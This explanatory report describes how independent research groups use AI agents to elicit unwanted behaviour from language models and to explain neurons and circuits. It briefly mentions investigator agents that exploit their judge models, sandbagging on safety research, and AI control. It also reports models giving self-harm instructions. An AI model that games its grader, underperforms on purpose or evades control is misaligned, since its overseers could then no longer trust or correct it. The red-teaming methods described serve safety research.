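# How independent research organisations use AI agents to automate alignment and interpretability work

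## Who these organisations are and what their AI agents do

In automated alignment and interpretability research, AI systems are used to study other AI systems. A language model receives a question about a second model, runs tests on it and returns an answer that a human researcher can check. Frontier companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general models, do much of this work on their own products. A number of independent organisations also do this work. They are nonprofits and university groups that do not develop frontier models and that no frontier company controls. They have less computing power than the frontier companies and usually less access to the models, but they do not sell the models they test.

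Alignment work aims to make an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, and to find out when it does not. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines interpretability as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do, beyond observing their outputs. An evaluation measures a property specified in advance, such as how often a model answers chemistry questions correctly. An audit is a more open search for problems, and the auditor may not know what there is to find. In a clear example from the same work, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and teams who did not know the goal had to discover it using different techniques.

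### The agent loop

The model being studied is called the subject model. The system that studies it is often an agent, a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, uses a tool and reads the result until it has an answer or runs out of budget. The tool may only send the subject model a prompt. In interpretability work, it often returns activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes an input. A neuron is one unit inside the network, and its activation on a given word is a single number.

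In an invented example, an agent is trying to work out what a neuron responds to. It starts with sentences on unrelated subjects. "The shop opens at seven" produces an activation of 8.2, while the others stay below 1. The agent guesses that the neuron responds to either numbers or shops. "The shop sold seven loaves" then gives 0.4, which counts against both guesses, while "The train leaves at noon" gives 7.9, which suggests times of day. The agent tests this new guess with more sentences. "The train leaves on Tuesday" gives 7.5, but "She woke at noon" gives only 1.1. The agent reports that the neuron responds to scheduled times, including days of the week, and not to clock times in general. It attaches the sentences and their activations so that a researcher can repeat the test.

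*AI agents help explain other AI systems*, a news article from MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL), describes an agent that tries the inputs "tree", "happiness" and "car" on an artificial neuron. "Car" produces the highest value, and the agent can then test planes and boats to see how broadly the neuron responds. A later MIT agent, MAIA, does this for models that process images. *AnyBottle* (2026) includes a version of MAIA's instructions, under which the agent runs one to three prompts or image edits at a time, updates its hypotheses after seeing the results, and stops when it is confident. After 25 rounds, the agent receives another prompt to conclude.

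*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter version of the loop, using an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. In each round, the agent analyses the previous results, states three to five hypotheses that could explain them, and proposes the next experiments with a reason for each. A separate program runs the experiments and returns the output. The run ends when the agent submits a final hypothesis without requesting another test. Runs averaged 4.5 rounds and about 14 tool calls.

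Researchers often then score the answers with a judge model, a language model that scores an output against a written criterion. Haklay and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5 to decide which published human explanation each of their agent's explanations matched. The practice is also common outside interpretability. Australia's Department of Industry, in *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), describes automated evaluation as scoring without direct human judgement on each item, and adds that a language model often does the scoring. A judge model can be wrong, so its judgements also need to be checked.

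An agent can try to explain features and circuits as well as neurons. A feature is a direction in a model's activations that often corresponds to a recognisable concept. Researchers often extract features by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rewrites activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. They can then test whether a feature has the effect expected from its description through steering, which means adding a direction to the activations to change the output. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out one task.

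Other agents work without access to the subject model's internals. An investigator agent searches for inputs that make a subject model show a specified behaviour, a process researchers call elicitation. An auditing agent tests the subject model over a whole scenario, often simulating both the user and the tools. An analysis agent reads transcripts and reports patterns in them. A transcript records the messages, tool calls and results from an agent's run and, where available, the chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts.

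### Why human labour became the bottleneck

Early interpretability work was largely manual. Barez and colleagues recount how researchers in the mid-2010s inspected individual neurons in small language networks and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. This method is too slow for current models. In *Oversight Assistants* (2026), Jacob Steinhardt, a co-founder of the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, counts 2.3 million neurons in Llama-3.1 70B, a 2024 Meta model. At ten minutes per neuron, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 190 years to inspect them all.

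Records of behaviour accumulate just as fast. A single collection of transcripts in Docent, Transluce's tool for reading them, can hold 400 million tokens (words or pieces of words), according to Steinhardt. With circuits, the difficulty is that the work is sequential. Haklay and colleagues note that a researcher forms a hypothesis from each pattern they find and then needs new prompts for it, and that a single analysis has typically taken several people substantial time. Checking finished work is also slow. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) reports that human experts took an average of 2.2 hours to rerun and assess each interpretability project.

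Steinhardt argues against relying on people both because of volume and because models' errors become harder for a person to notice as the models improve. Giving the person an ordinary chatbot would not solve this, he argues, because the chatbot would become a better overseer than a human only once general AI systems had passed human ability, which would be too late.

### Three degrees of automation

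The simplest arrangement is a fixed script that calls a language model once. A researcher decides which experiments to run, the script runs them, and the model interprets all the output. Haklay and colleagues built such a script to compare with their agent. It applied every available tool to ten example prompts, drew ten altered prompts at random for the tests that swap activations between runs, and passed all the results to Claude. Claude could not request further experiments, so it could not test an informative case if the random draw missed it.

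An agent that designs its own experiments can go back and test that case. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) presents SAIA, the successor to MAIA. SAIA writes its experiments as free-form code and can reuse variables from earlier ones. It can generate images from text, edit an image to change one attribute, and retrieve the images that most strongly activate a given unit. This freedom requires more model calls and does not guarantee a better explanation. In the tests by Haklay and colleagues, the agent did about as well as the one-pass script.

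Researchers can also train a model for the job. Steinhardt argues for this because many oversight tasks are hard to perform but comparatively easy to check. For example, it is difficult to find a situation in which a coding assistant inserts malware into a user's program, but once someone finds one, the malware is easy to see. A judge model can therefore score a very large number of attempts, and developers can use the scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers can check descriptions of neurons in a similar way. A language model uses the description to predict where the neuron will be active, and the researchers compare the prediction with the real activations.

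*Predictive Concept Decoders*, which Transluce published in December 2025, replaces the hand-designed cycle of hypothesis and test with the single training objective of predicting a subject model's behaviour from its activations. This produces an oversight model, meaning one trained specifically to predict, test or answer questions about another model's behaviour. An oversight model can also be an agent, because a specially trained investigator may still work in a loop.

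This third approach matters a good deal to organisations outside the frontier companies. If skill at oversight comes from specialised data rather than general capability, a small laboratory can do first-rate oversight without training a frontier model. Steinhardt cites a model with about 8 billion parameters that, after being trained specifically to describe neurons, did so better than the much larger GPT-4. That is encouraging, but neuron descriptions can always be checked against the true activations. A commenter on the essay asked about failures that nobody can easily verify, such as cheating that deceives expert programmers or deliberate underperformance on safety research. The reply was that such properties should, hopefully, reduce to simpler concepts that can be checked, but whether they do is an open question.

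### The organisations

Steinhardt, who also runs an AI safety group at the University of California, Berkeley, launched Transluce in October 2024 with Sarah Schwettmann, who had co-led the MIT work on interpretability agents. In their founding letter, they argued that tools for examining AI must be scalable, which means using AI agents in place of manual labour, and open. They wanted openness because a company should not be the main judge of the safety of a product it sells, so outsiders must be able to inspect and improve the methods of assessment. They planned to work first on models that anyone can download, where the public could check the analysis, and then to bring the vetted methods to frontier companies and governments.

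In the recorded talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Schwettmann describes the technical side of the plan as training specialised oversight agents on vast amounts of safety-relevant data to keep pace with AI capabilities. Transluce's *Research* page now divides the work into evaluations, the training of oversight models, and investigations of AI agents' activity on the public internet. Transluce also supplies Docent to other organisations, and said in a fundraising appeal that more than 25 had used it, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

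METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies the most advanced agents to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Beth Barnes founded it in 2022 as ARC Evals, part of the Alignment Research Center, and it took its current name in 2023, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*. METR historically measured what agents can do on a computer. More recently, it has also studied whether agents might take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain them.

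Redwood Research is a nonprofit for AI safety and security. Its chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, has done empirical alignment work there since mid-2021, according to the organisation's *Buck Shlegeris* page. In *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems*, Redwood says it introduced AI control, a field that looks for safeguards that work even if a model deliberately acts against its developers.

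EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a Discord chat server, where Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao gathered people who wanted to reproduce OpenAI's GPT-3 in the open. It became a nonprofit research institute in early 2023 and has 15 full- and part-time staff. Its Pythia models come with checkpoints saved during training and the order of the training data, so others can study how a model learns. Haklay and colleagues studied one of these models.

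The university groups are smaller and overlap. The MIT group, which includes Jacob Andreas and Antonio Torralba, built the early interpretability agents. Tal Haklay of the Technion in Israel and Nikhil Prakash of Northeastern University in Boston lead the work on agents that explain circuits, with Andreas and Torralba among their co-authors. At the University of Chicago, Bai and colleagues, including one from Carnegie Mellon University, build agents that check interpretability research by running its code, whereas a conventional reviewer might read only the paper.

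### Who counts as independent

Independence is defined above by control, but funding can also affect it. METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier companies, though it uses free model access from the companies. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* allows it to accept money from AI developers and their employees, provided that no funder gains editorial control or places a subject off limits, and requires it to publish the proportions of its funding that come from these sources. In 2025, 6% of Transluce's revenue came from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32% from those of Anthropic employees, all as unrestricted donations, and none came from the companies themselves. Readers can take these published figures into account, but Transluce still depends on the donations.

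Some universities have such ties too. MIT CSAIL lists an Amazon Research Award among the sources of support for its early agents, and Transluce counts Amazon as an AI developer. University projects also depend on AI developers' models, and no funding policy addresses this dependence. The Technion and Northeastern agent runs on an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model judges it. The Chicago system runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

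Some organisations are hard to classify as independent or not. Government institutes do not train frontier models and belong to no company, but they answer to governments that have their own aims. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan and the European Union. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) gives confident adoption of AI as one purpose of shared testing methods. Goodfire, a for-profit interpretability company, is not a frontier company but has commercial interests in the field, and Bai and colleagues built their checking agents with its software. Company-funded fellowships are closer still to the frontier companies. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a study of agents that propose and test alignment methods, came from the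 Anthropic Fellows Program.

### Four kinds of access

What an independent organisation can study depends on its access to the model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and researchers with suitable hardware can read and change its internals. API access lets researchers use a model over the internet and see its outputs, but not its internals. With donated credits, the AI company covers the cost of API access. Embedded access lets outside evaluators work inside a company on its systems and records. For example, two METR researchers and Redwood's chief scientist spent six unpaid days at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

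Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort model access by depth in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Black-box access shows outputs, sometimes with the chain of thought. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access adds the activations and allows further training. An open-weight model gives everyone white-box access, whereas an ordinary API is mostly black-box, regardless of who pays for it. Embedded access fits the scale less well because much of its value lies in company records, which Charnock and colleagues treat separately as information about the model. An investigator agent can therefore work on a commercial model through its API, but an agent that explains neurons or circuits generally needs open weights. The circuit studies that Haklay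 and colleagues revisited all concern older, openly available models such as GPT-2.

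## Training agents to find inputs that bring out unexpected behaviour

Elicitation starts with a behaviour, such as presenting a popular misconception as fact, and searches for a prompt that makes a language model produce it. People have found many strange behaviours through long conversations with models, but this is expensive and hard to scale. Earlier automatic searches covered a narrow range of tasks and often returned gibberish. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write the prompts. The team came from Transluce, Stanford, MIT and Berkeley, and Transluce released an early version of the work on the day the organisation launched in October 2024.

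The investigator is simpler than most agents. It reads the target and writes a single prompt, with no tools or second turn. Nearly all the trial and error happens during training. Older methods ran a new, computationally intensive search for every target, whereas a trained investigator can attempt a new target with a few model calls.

### Elicitation as inference

Even short prompts are far too numerous to try one by one. Li and colleagues therefore treat elicitation as a problem of inference, in which the response is known and the prompt is unknown. Write y for the target response and x for a prompt. Bayes' rule then gives the distribution from which an ideal investigator would draw:

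p(x | y) ∝ p(x) × p(y | x)

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the subject model gives response y to prompt x, and p(x) is the probability of the prompt as text, which is high for fluent language and tiny for gibberish. An investigator that samples in proportion to the product of the two will favour prompts that read naturally and are likely to produce y. It will also return different prompts on different tries, whereas a pure optimiser would keep returning its one best answer.

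To approximate this distribution, Li and colleagues train the investigator, written pθ(x | y), to maximise a sum of three terms:

E[log p(y | x)] + β₁ H(pθ) − β₂ H(pθ, p)

The first term rewards prompts that make the target response likely, and the entropy H(pθ) rewards variety. The cross-entropy H(pθ, p) is the average of −log p(x), which is large for unnatural text, so subtracting it penalises gibberish. If both weights equal 1, the sum for a given target is log p(y) minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the investigator's distribution and p(x | y). That divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the sum is highest when the investigator's distribution equals p(x | y), the posterior given by Bayes' rule.

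In practice Li and colleagues used lower weights, such as β₁ = 0.2 and β₂ = 0.1 for the prompt-writing step of the hallucination test described below. With those weights, the best possible investigator samples prompts in proportion to p(y | x)⁵ × √p(x), so effectiveness counts for much more and naturalness for less.

An invented example shows the size of the change. The target is the phrase "over the lazy dog", and there are only three candidate prompts.

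| Prompt | Relative p(x) | Chance of the target response | Share under Bayes' rule | Share under the lower weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The start of the sentence, "The quick brown fox jumps" | 8 | 0.50 | 69% | 9% |
| A request to repeat the phrase | 2 | 0.90 | 31% | 88% |
| A string of gibberish | 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.02% | 3% |

Bayes' rule gives most of the probability to the natural continuation. With the lower weights, the investigator mostly asks the model to repeat the phrase, and the probability of gibberish is no longer negligible. Real training only approximates either optimum, but the experiments did show the tendency towards blunt prompts.

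### Three stages of training

Li and colleagues trained the investigator to predict a prompt from a response. Getting a response from a prompt is easy, so they took prompts from a dataset, recorded the subject model's response to each, and fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3.1 8B on the reversed pairs. One version used 110,163 pairs built on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. Another used about a million pairs built on UltraChat, whose prompts are synthetic. The trained investigator writes prompts on the right subject, such as prompts about education for a response about teaching strategies. But this stage of training doesn't check whether the prompts produce the response.

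Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adds that check. The investigator writes several prompts for the same target response, and the researchers compute how probable the subject model finds that response after each one. They then pair the prompts and train the investigator to favour the prompt in each pair that made the target response more probable, with a penalty for straying far from the investigator's earlier version. They repeat the cycle with prompts from the improved investigator. DPO needs no judge model here, because the subject model's probabilities serve as the reward. The researchers must be able to obtain those probabilities for a response they supply, so the method works with open-weight models but not through an ordinary chat interface.

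Used on its own, DPO tends to converge on a single strategy. Some of the investigators that Li and colleagues trained learned to write "repeat after me" followed by the target. This works, but it reveals little about the subject model except that it repeats text when asked.

To force variety, the last stage trains further investigators under a changed reward:

log p(y | x) − λ log p_old(x | y)

Here p_old is the average of the investigators from all earlier rounds. A prompt loses reward if those investigators are already likely to produce it. One of the experiments used a λ of 0.5. At that value, if the earlier investigators are 100,000 times as likely to write prompt A as prompt B, prompt A must make the target response about 316 times as likely as prompt B does to earn the same reward. After each round, the researchers mix the new investigator into the average. This procedure is a form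 of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a 1956 method that solves a hard optimisation problem as a series of simpler ones and averages the solutions.

Li and colleagues measured each stage on 4,096 passages that the base version of Llama-3.1 8B had generated from web text, so at least one working prompt existed for every target. Scores are log-probabilities, so values nearer zero are better. The reverse model averaged −1.229. DPO raised this to −0.922, but entropy, the measure of variety, fell from 0.897 to 0.400. The next round, which could no longer rely on repetition, placed factual tables before the target passage, and a later round used natural lead-ins. The mixture of all four rounds had an entropy of 1.432 but averaged −1.150, worse than DPO alone. Its variety helped when the investigator could make several attempts, the best of which scored −0.528, compared with −0.621 for DPO.

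### A worked example with hallucinations

Most behaviours of interest can be worded in many ways. In their hallucination test, Li and colleagues took wrong answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong, and looked for prompts that would lead Llama-3.1 8B to support them. This gave 3,600 targets, including the belief that matadors wave red capes because the colour angers bulls. A judge model assessed whether each response supported the false claim, and the reward was the probability it assigned to "yes".

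The researchers divided the search into two steps. One investigator wrote a response that would satisfy the judge, and another looked for a prompt that would produce that response. Both investigators went through the three training stages. In a separate comparison, two-step training did much better, reaching −0.70, while one-step training directly on the judge's score did no better than the reverse model, at −1.13 for both.

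For the matador target, the investigator generated a question about which visual and auditory cues matadors use to provoke the bull. The subject model's answer was that the movement and colour of the cape stimulate the bull's instinct to charge. Somebody curious about bullfighting could easily have written the prompt, which did not mention the false belief that the cape's colour provokes the bull.

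The full method succeeded on 85.2% of the targets. The investigator had 25 attempts at each target, and a target counted as reached if any attempt worked, so this figure is not the share of responses in which the model hallucinated. If all targets were equally hard and all attempts independent, a success rate of just over 7% per prompt would produce the same figure. The reverse model alone reached 81.7% and DPO 83.7%, so most of the result came from combining 25 attempts with the stage that takes the least compute. Pooling the attempts from three rounds, 75 for each target, raised the figure to 93%.

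Some of the successes are also weaker than the word "hallucination" suggests. To elicit the false claim that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires, the investigator wrote a dramatic first-person account of being bitten. The model continued in the same style and described an enzyme in the vampire's saliva. The response supports the claim, but most readers would call it fiction.

The same difficulty affects a companion test on 3,804 descriptions of disordered behaviour, which GPT-4o extracted from a psychiatric manual. The investigators elicited 80.7% of these behaviours from the same subject model in 25 attempts, compared with 75.5% for the reverse model. Several prompts for hoarding asked the model to rewrite a passage from the perspective of someone who struggles to let things go. A model that complies shows that it can write such a character, which is weak evidence that it has the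 tendency itself.

### Behaviours too rare to sample

A judge's score can only guide the search if some responses score better than others. For a serious failure in a well-trained model, nearly every sampled response may be harmless, so all the prompts look equally ineffective. Rare failures still matter because many people use the models. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* identifies scale as a major difficulty for evaluations, which might cover only thousands of examples. If a behaviour appears once in a million conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of catching it, while a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 100 cases in that time.

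*Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models*, published by Transluce in June 2025, describes the propensity bound (PRBO), a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's responses meet a criterion written in plain language. Investigator agents use the bound to guide their search for inputs, so they can make progress before the behaviour has appeared in any ordinary sample.

Statisticians have a standard way to derive a bound of this kind. The inequality below is the general one and not Transluce's exact definition. Let p(y) be the subject model's distribution over responses to one prompt, and let r(y) be the judge's score, between 0 and 1. Let q(y) be a helper distribution that concentrates on responses with the behaviour. Then:

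log E_p[r(y)] ≥ E_q[log r(y) + log p(y) − log q(y)]

The left side is the log of the average score under normal use. Random sampling cannot measure that average when it is very small. The right side needs only samples from the helper, and depends on how well each sampled response meets the criterion and how likely the subject model would have been to produce it unaided.

Suppose a prompt brings out a behaviour in 2 of every 10,000 responses. A researcher who samples 100 responses has a 98% chance of never seeing it. Suppose also that only two responses show the behaviour, with probabilities of 0.00015 and 0.00005, and that the helper produces each of them half the time. The judge scores both as 1. The ratios of p to q are 0.0003 and 0.0001, and averaging their logarithms, then exponentiating, gives a bound of about 1.7 in 10,000, a little below the true rate. If a second prompt made both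 responses ten times less likely, its bound would also be ten times lower. Plain sampling would probably show nothing for either prompt, but the search can compare their bounds and develop the first.

The accuracy of a bound like this depends on the helper and the judge. If the helper misses the most likely harmful responses, the bound will be too low, which is a cautious error. The bound will be too high if the judge counts harmless responses as harmful, and a search that maximises the bound will tend to find those responses.

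The subject models were all open-weight, from the Llama 3.1, Llama 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3 families. Open-weight models suit the method because calculating the right side of the inequality requires the probability of each response. The investigators found previously unknown behaviours, including cases in which models encouraged self-harm after ordinary-seeming prompts. 3Blue1Brown compares the underlying problem of training a model when the reward is extremely sparse or absent with the research problems of frontier model development.

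### What more computing power buys

Transluce returned to fixed target strings in August 2026 with *Scaling Laws for Exact String Elicitation*, which it groups with its work on oversight models. A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates performance to resources such as parameters, training data or computing power. Exact strings are well suited to measuring a scaling law because success does not depend on a judge's opinion.

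The earlier experiments by Li and colleagues showed that extra computing power helps unevenly. Each ran on a single machine with eight A100 or H100 chips, which is within reach of a university group. More attempts per target improved the result on hallucinations from 85% to 93%. But the Frank–Wolfe procedure gained little after about four rounds of training, and too much DPO made performance fall sharply, with the investigator writing gibberish.

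A larger investigator was not always necessary. On one set of exact strings, an investigator with 1 billion parameters reached 100% after ten rounds of DPO, while one with 8 billion reached 99% after four rounds. On a second set of target responses, the smaller model reached 84% and the larger 100%. These comparisons all used Llama-3.1 8B as the subject model. They support Steinhardt's argument that specialised training can substitute for general capability, but they don't show how large an investigator must be to search a model many times that size.

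### A public catalogue of strange behaviour

The studies above began with a list of targets and measured how many the investigator could reach. In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) used automated search to build a public catalogue of how current models misbehave. Transluce released the catalogue in July 2026, with more than 175,000 annotated transcripts grouped into over 1,300 patterns. The searches covered five broad kinds of problem, including harm to the user, misinformation and false accounts of the model's own actions.

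All six subject models have open weights: Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Gemma 4 31B, Nemotron 3 Ultra, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Inkling. The three whose names give a size have 27, 35 and 31 billion parameters, several times as many as the model that Li and colleagues studied. Chowdhury and colleagues used a white-box method that gradually changed prompts to elicit a behaviour, and a black-box method that generated a large number of prompts and tested them all. The black-box method in principle needs only API access.

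Some of the results are odd but harmless, such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash answering an English question about a lifeboat dilemma in Russian. Others are dangerous. Nemotron 3 Ultra gave self-injury instructions to a user who asked for a ritual to seal a promise between friends. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B told a user who described the family's medical costs that suicide was the only loving option. The same response then listed a crisis line and urged the user to seek help, so a keyword filter that looked for the crisis line could have classed it as safe.

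The catalogue is more useful than a list of successes because it includes how often each pattern occurs. To estimate these rates, Chowdhury and colleagues grouped similar prompts and sampled many new responses from the subject model. Some behaviours appeared in about 1% of responses and others nearly every time. To reproduce a behaviour with a 1% rate, a researcher needs about 300 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A language model also ranked the entries by how surprising or dangerous they were.

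Developers who build on one of these models can use the catalogue to look for failures they may have inherited, but it does not explain those failures. Chowdhury and colleagues say they have no good answer yet to why DeepSeek-V4-Flash switches to Russian. To find out, they suggest varying parts of the prompt, tracing the behaviour to training data or applying interpretability tools.

Task elicitation, which Brown and colleagues presented at the EMNLP conference on language processing in 2025, builds new evaluations instead of single prompts. Researchers can run the same questions on several models and compare their failure rates. A single prompt is less useful for comparison because the search that fitted it to one model may have exploited a sensitivity to particular wording that other models lack. However, an evaluation's average can hide the one phrasing that triggers a severe response.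 Researchers can combine the two approaches by using an elicited prompt as the starting point for an evaluation.

### Judges that accept the wrong thing

Any search for a behaviour without fixed wording depends on a judge model, and even a judge that rarely errs can flag more false cases than real ones. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 1 of 10,000 responses and the judge wrongly accepts 1 harmless response in 1,000. Among 10,000 random responses, there will be about one real case and ten false positives. The problem is worse with an investigator trained on the judge's score than with random sampling, because the investigator learns to produce whatever the judge accepts. Li and colleagues saw some of their investigators exploit judges in this way and left a systematic study of the problem to future work.

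Chowdhury and colleagues' initial judge for self-harm counted advice to apply ice to the skin as harmful. The judge used a rubric, a series of yes-or-no questions about the response, and the search exposed a gap in it. The researchers refined the rubric for each behaviour over several rounds. In each round, a person labelled whether transcripts from the search really showed the behaviour. Where the judge's labels differed from the person's, a language model agent revised the questions. This continued until the two sets of labels matched consistently.

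This repair is sensible because people check the cases where a judge is most likely to fail. It also brings back some of the human labour that automation was meant to remove, although people now review each type of behaviour rather than each transcript. Agreement between the judge and the human reviewers on one batch of transcripts does not guarantee agreement on the next, since a longer search may find another gap.

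A separate concern is that the judge was sometimes the same model as the subject. In the hallucination test, the same version of Llama-3.1 8B served as both the subject model and the judge that supplied the training reward. A model that has learned a misconception may misjudge whether a response endorses it, although here the judge only had to compare the response with a given claim. In WeirdChat, Gemma 4 31B judged transcripts from all six subject models, including its own. The human review reduces this risk but does not remove it.

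### From open models to closed ones

Independent organisations can run these searches most easily on open-weight models, but far more people may use a closed commercial model. Researchers can instead find prompts on an open model and try them on a closed one. When Li and colleagues tested safeguards, prompts developed against Llama-3.1 8B transferred almost perfectly to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on one benchmark, but worked at most 28% of the time on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

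A prompt found on a small open model can expose a problem in a much larger closed one, so outsiders can learn something with API access alone. But a failed transfer is weak evidence that the closed model is safe, because the search never adapted to that model. Both closed models are now old, so the figures are of little use for judging current ones. Running a black-box search directly against a commercial model avoids the transfer problem, but each attempt requires an API call, and the search no longer has the probabilities that made training efficient.

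### What elicitation says about ordinary use

Even a reliable judge and a reproducible prompt leave open how often the behaviour occurs in practice. The rate in use depends on two quantities for every possible prompt:

rate in use = sum over all x of D(x) × p(behaviour | x)

Here D(x) is the share of real conversations that contain prompt x. An investigator looks for prompts with a high p(behaviour | x), and the rates in WeirdChat estimate that quantity for particular groups of prompts. Neither the search nor the rates measure D(x). In a hypothetical case, one kind of message triggers a behaviour 40% of the time but makes up only 1 in 50 million messages, while another triggers it 0.1% of the time and makes up 1 in 1,000. The second kind causes 125 times as many incidents, but a search for the most effective prompt would return the first.

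The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* states the problem formally. For a given distribution of inputs, the task is to estimate the probability that a model's output has a particular property, even when that probability is too small to detect by random sampling. Elicitation proves that the probability is above zero for some input, but estimating it across the distribution also requires knowing how typical that input is.

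The naturalness of prompts therefore matters for more than style. The term p(x) in the investigator's objective is an imperfect stand-in for D(x) because it measures how plausible the subject model finds a piece of text, not how often people send it. The low weight on p(x) weakens it further. A fluent prompt can also be contrived. In WeirdChat, Inkling made a sexual advance to a user who had asked how to clean grout. The question is grammatical and plausible, but it describes the user as on hands and knees, a total mess and getting dirty. Few real questions about grout would contain so many double meanings.

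One possible remedy is to search for kinds of question instead of exact wordings. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) criticise prompt optimisation for finding strings that real users are unlikely to write. Their method searches for categories of user query, described in ordinary language, that lead a model to violate its character specification. A category can be broad enough to occur in real use, and its share of traffic is easier to estimate than that of a single sentence. The work came from the Anthropic Fellows Program and Anthropic, not an independent organisation, but outsiders could apply the idea to models they can query.

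Public conversations can supply part of the missing distribution of real user inputs. OpenAI used prompts from WildChat to predict how often GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 would show undesirable behaviour in real use. Its predictions were within about a factor of three on average. This is encouraging for independent organisations, because WildChat is open to anyone. The dataset contains a million conversations that people agreed to share between April 2023 and May 2024 in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But those users may differ from today's, and current agents receive tasks that hardly existed then.

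The dataset is also too small for the rarest failures. A behaviour that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear even if a researcher replayed all one million. Investigator agents are useful for these cases because they can find the behaviour without waiting for it to occur. Schwettmann describes their purpose as learning the distribution of situations that trigger failures, and so measuring how close a system is to failing in deployment. An outside group cannot confirm such a measurement for a closed model by itself, because it lacks the records of real use that allowed OpenAI to check its predictions.

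## Agents that explain neurons, features and circuits

Eliciting a behaviour shows that a model can produce it, but not what happens inside the model when it does. To find out, researchers describe the model's internal components in words. They start with single neurons or features, then work out how these combine into circuits. Language models now do much of this work, and the methods differ mainly in how freely the language model can choose its experiments.

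### Describing a neuron in one pass

OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* introduced the usual method in 2023. GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, and proposed an explanation. It then tested the explanation by using it to predict the neuron's activations. The explanations scored only about 0.15 on average, where 1 is perfect. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of notes from David Bau's lab at Northeastern University, adds that scores fell sharply as the model being explained got larger.

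Transluce improved on this in October 2024 with *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang et al., 2024), which described all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers ran the model on a million chatbot conversations and 10 billion tokens of web text, and kept the excerpts that activated each neuron most. For each neuron, an explainer model read 10 to 20 of these excerpts, with the most strongly activating words in brackets, and wrote 25 candidate descriptions. A second model, the simulator, used each description to predict the neuron's activation on every token of new excerpts. Twenty of these excerpts activated the neuron strongly, and five were random ones included to penalise descriptions vague enough to fit any text.

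The score is the Pearson correlation between the real activations a and the simulated ones s:

r = cov(a, s) / (σₐ σₛ)

Here cov is the covariance and σ is the standard deviation. A score of 1 means the prediction rises and falls exactly in proportion to the real activation, and 0 means the two have no linear relation.

One neuron in the model's last layer shows why several attempts help. Its excerpts included a notice to shareholders in capital letters, a passage in Russian and another in Italian about black holes. A candidate description about technical terms scored 0.04, one about stability and reliability scored 0.08, and one about the capital letters A and B scored 0.28. The best, which listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86. Choi and colleagues then trained the explainer on top-scoring descriptions like this one. Fifty attempts by the trained explainer did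 as well as about 150 by the original.

The whole job cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron. Three-quarters of this paid for calls to GPT-4o mini, the OpenAI model the explainer was built on, and the rest paid for 2,891 hours of GPU time. A human expert took six hours to describe 100 neurons, covering either the positive or the negative activations of each, while the automated system covered both.

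The automated descriptions also scored slightly better than the expert's, at 0.61 against 0.55, although the expert could see the simulator's scores and revise. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the automated descriptions, because Choi and colleagues had trained the simulator on machine-written descriptions. With an untrained simulator, the automated descriptions still scored higher, at 0.38 against 0.34. Both scores were much lower, so a score of 0.61 is hard to interpret without knowing which simulator produced it.

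A high score is also weak evidence of how the neuron behaves on ordinary text, since most of the test excerpts were ones that activated it strongly. Users of Transluce's tools found "bible" neurons that were active on passages unrelated to the Bible. A developer who suppressed such a neuron to remove religious content could unknowingly change other behaviour.

### Cheaper tests of a description

EleutherAI applied the one-pass method to features from sparse autoencoders, which can number in the millions for a single model. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues estimated in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) that an open-weight Llama model with 70 billion parameters could explain a million features for $200. Transluce's cost per neuron was about 230 times as high, largely because it covered generating and scoring up to 50 descriptions of each neuron, 25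 for each sign of activation.

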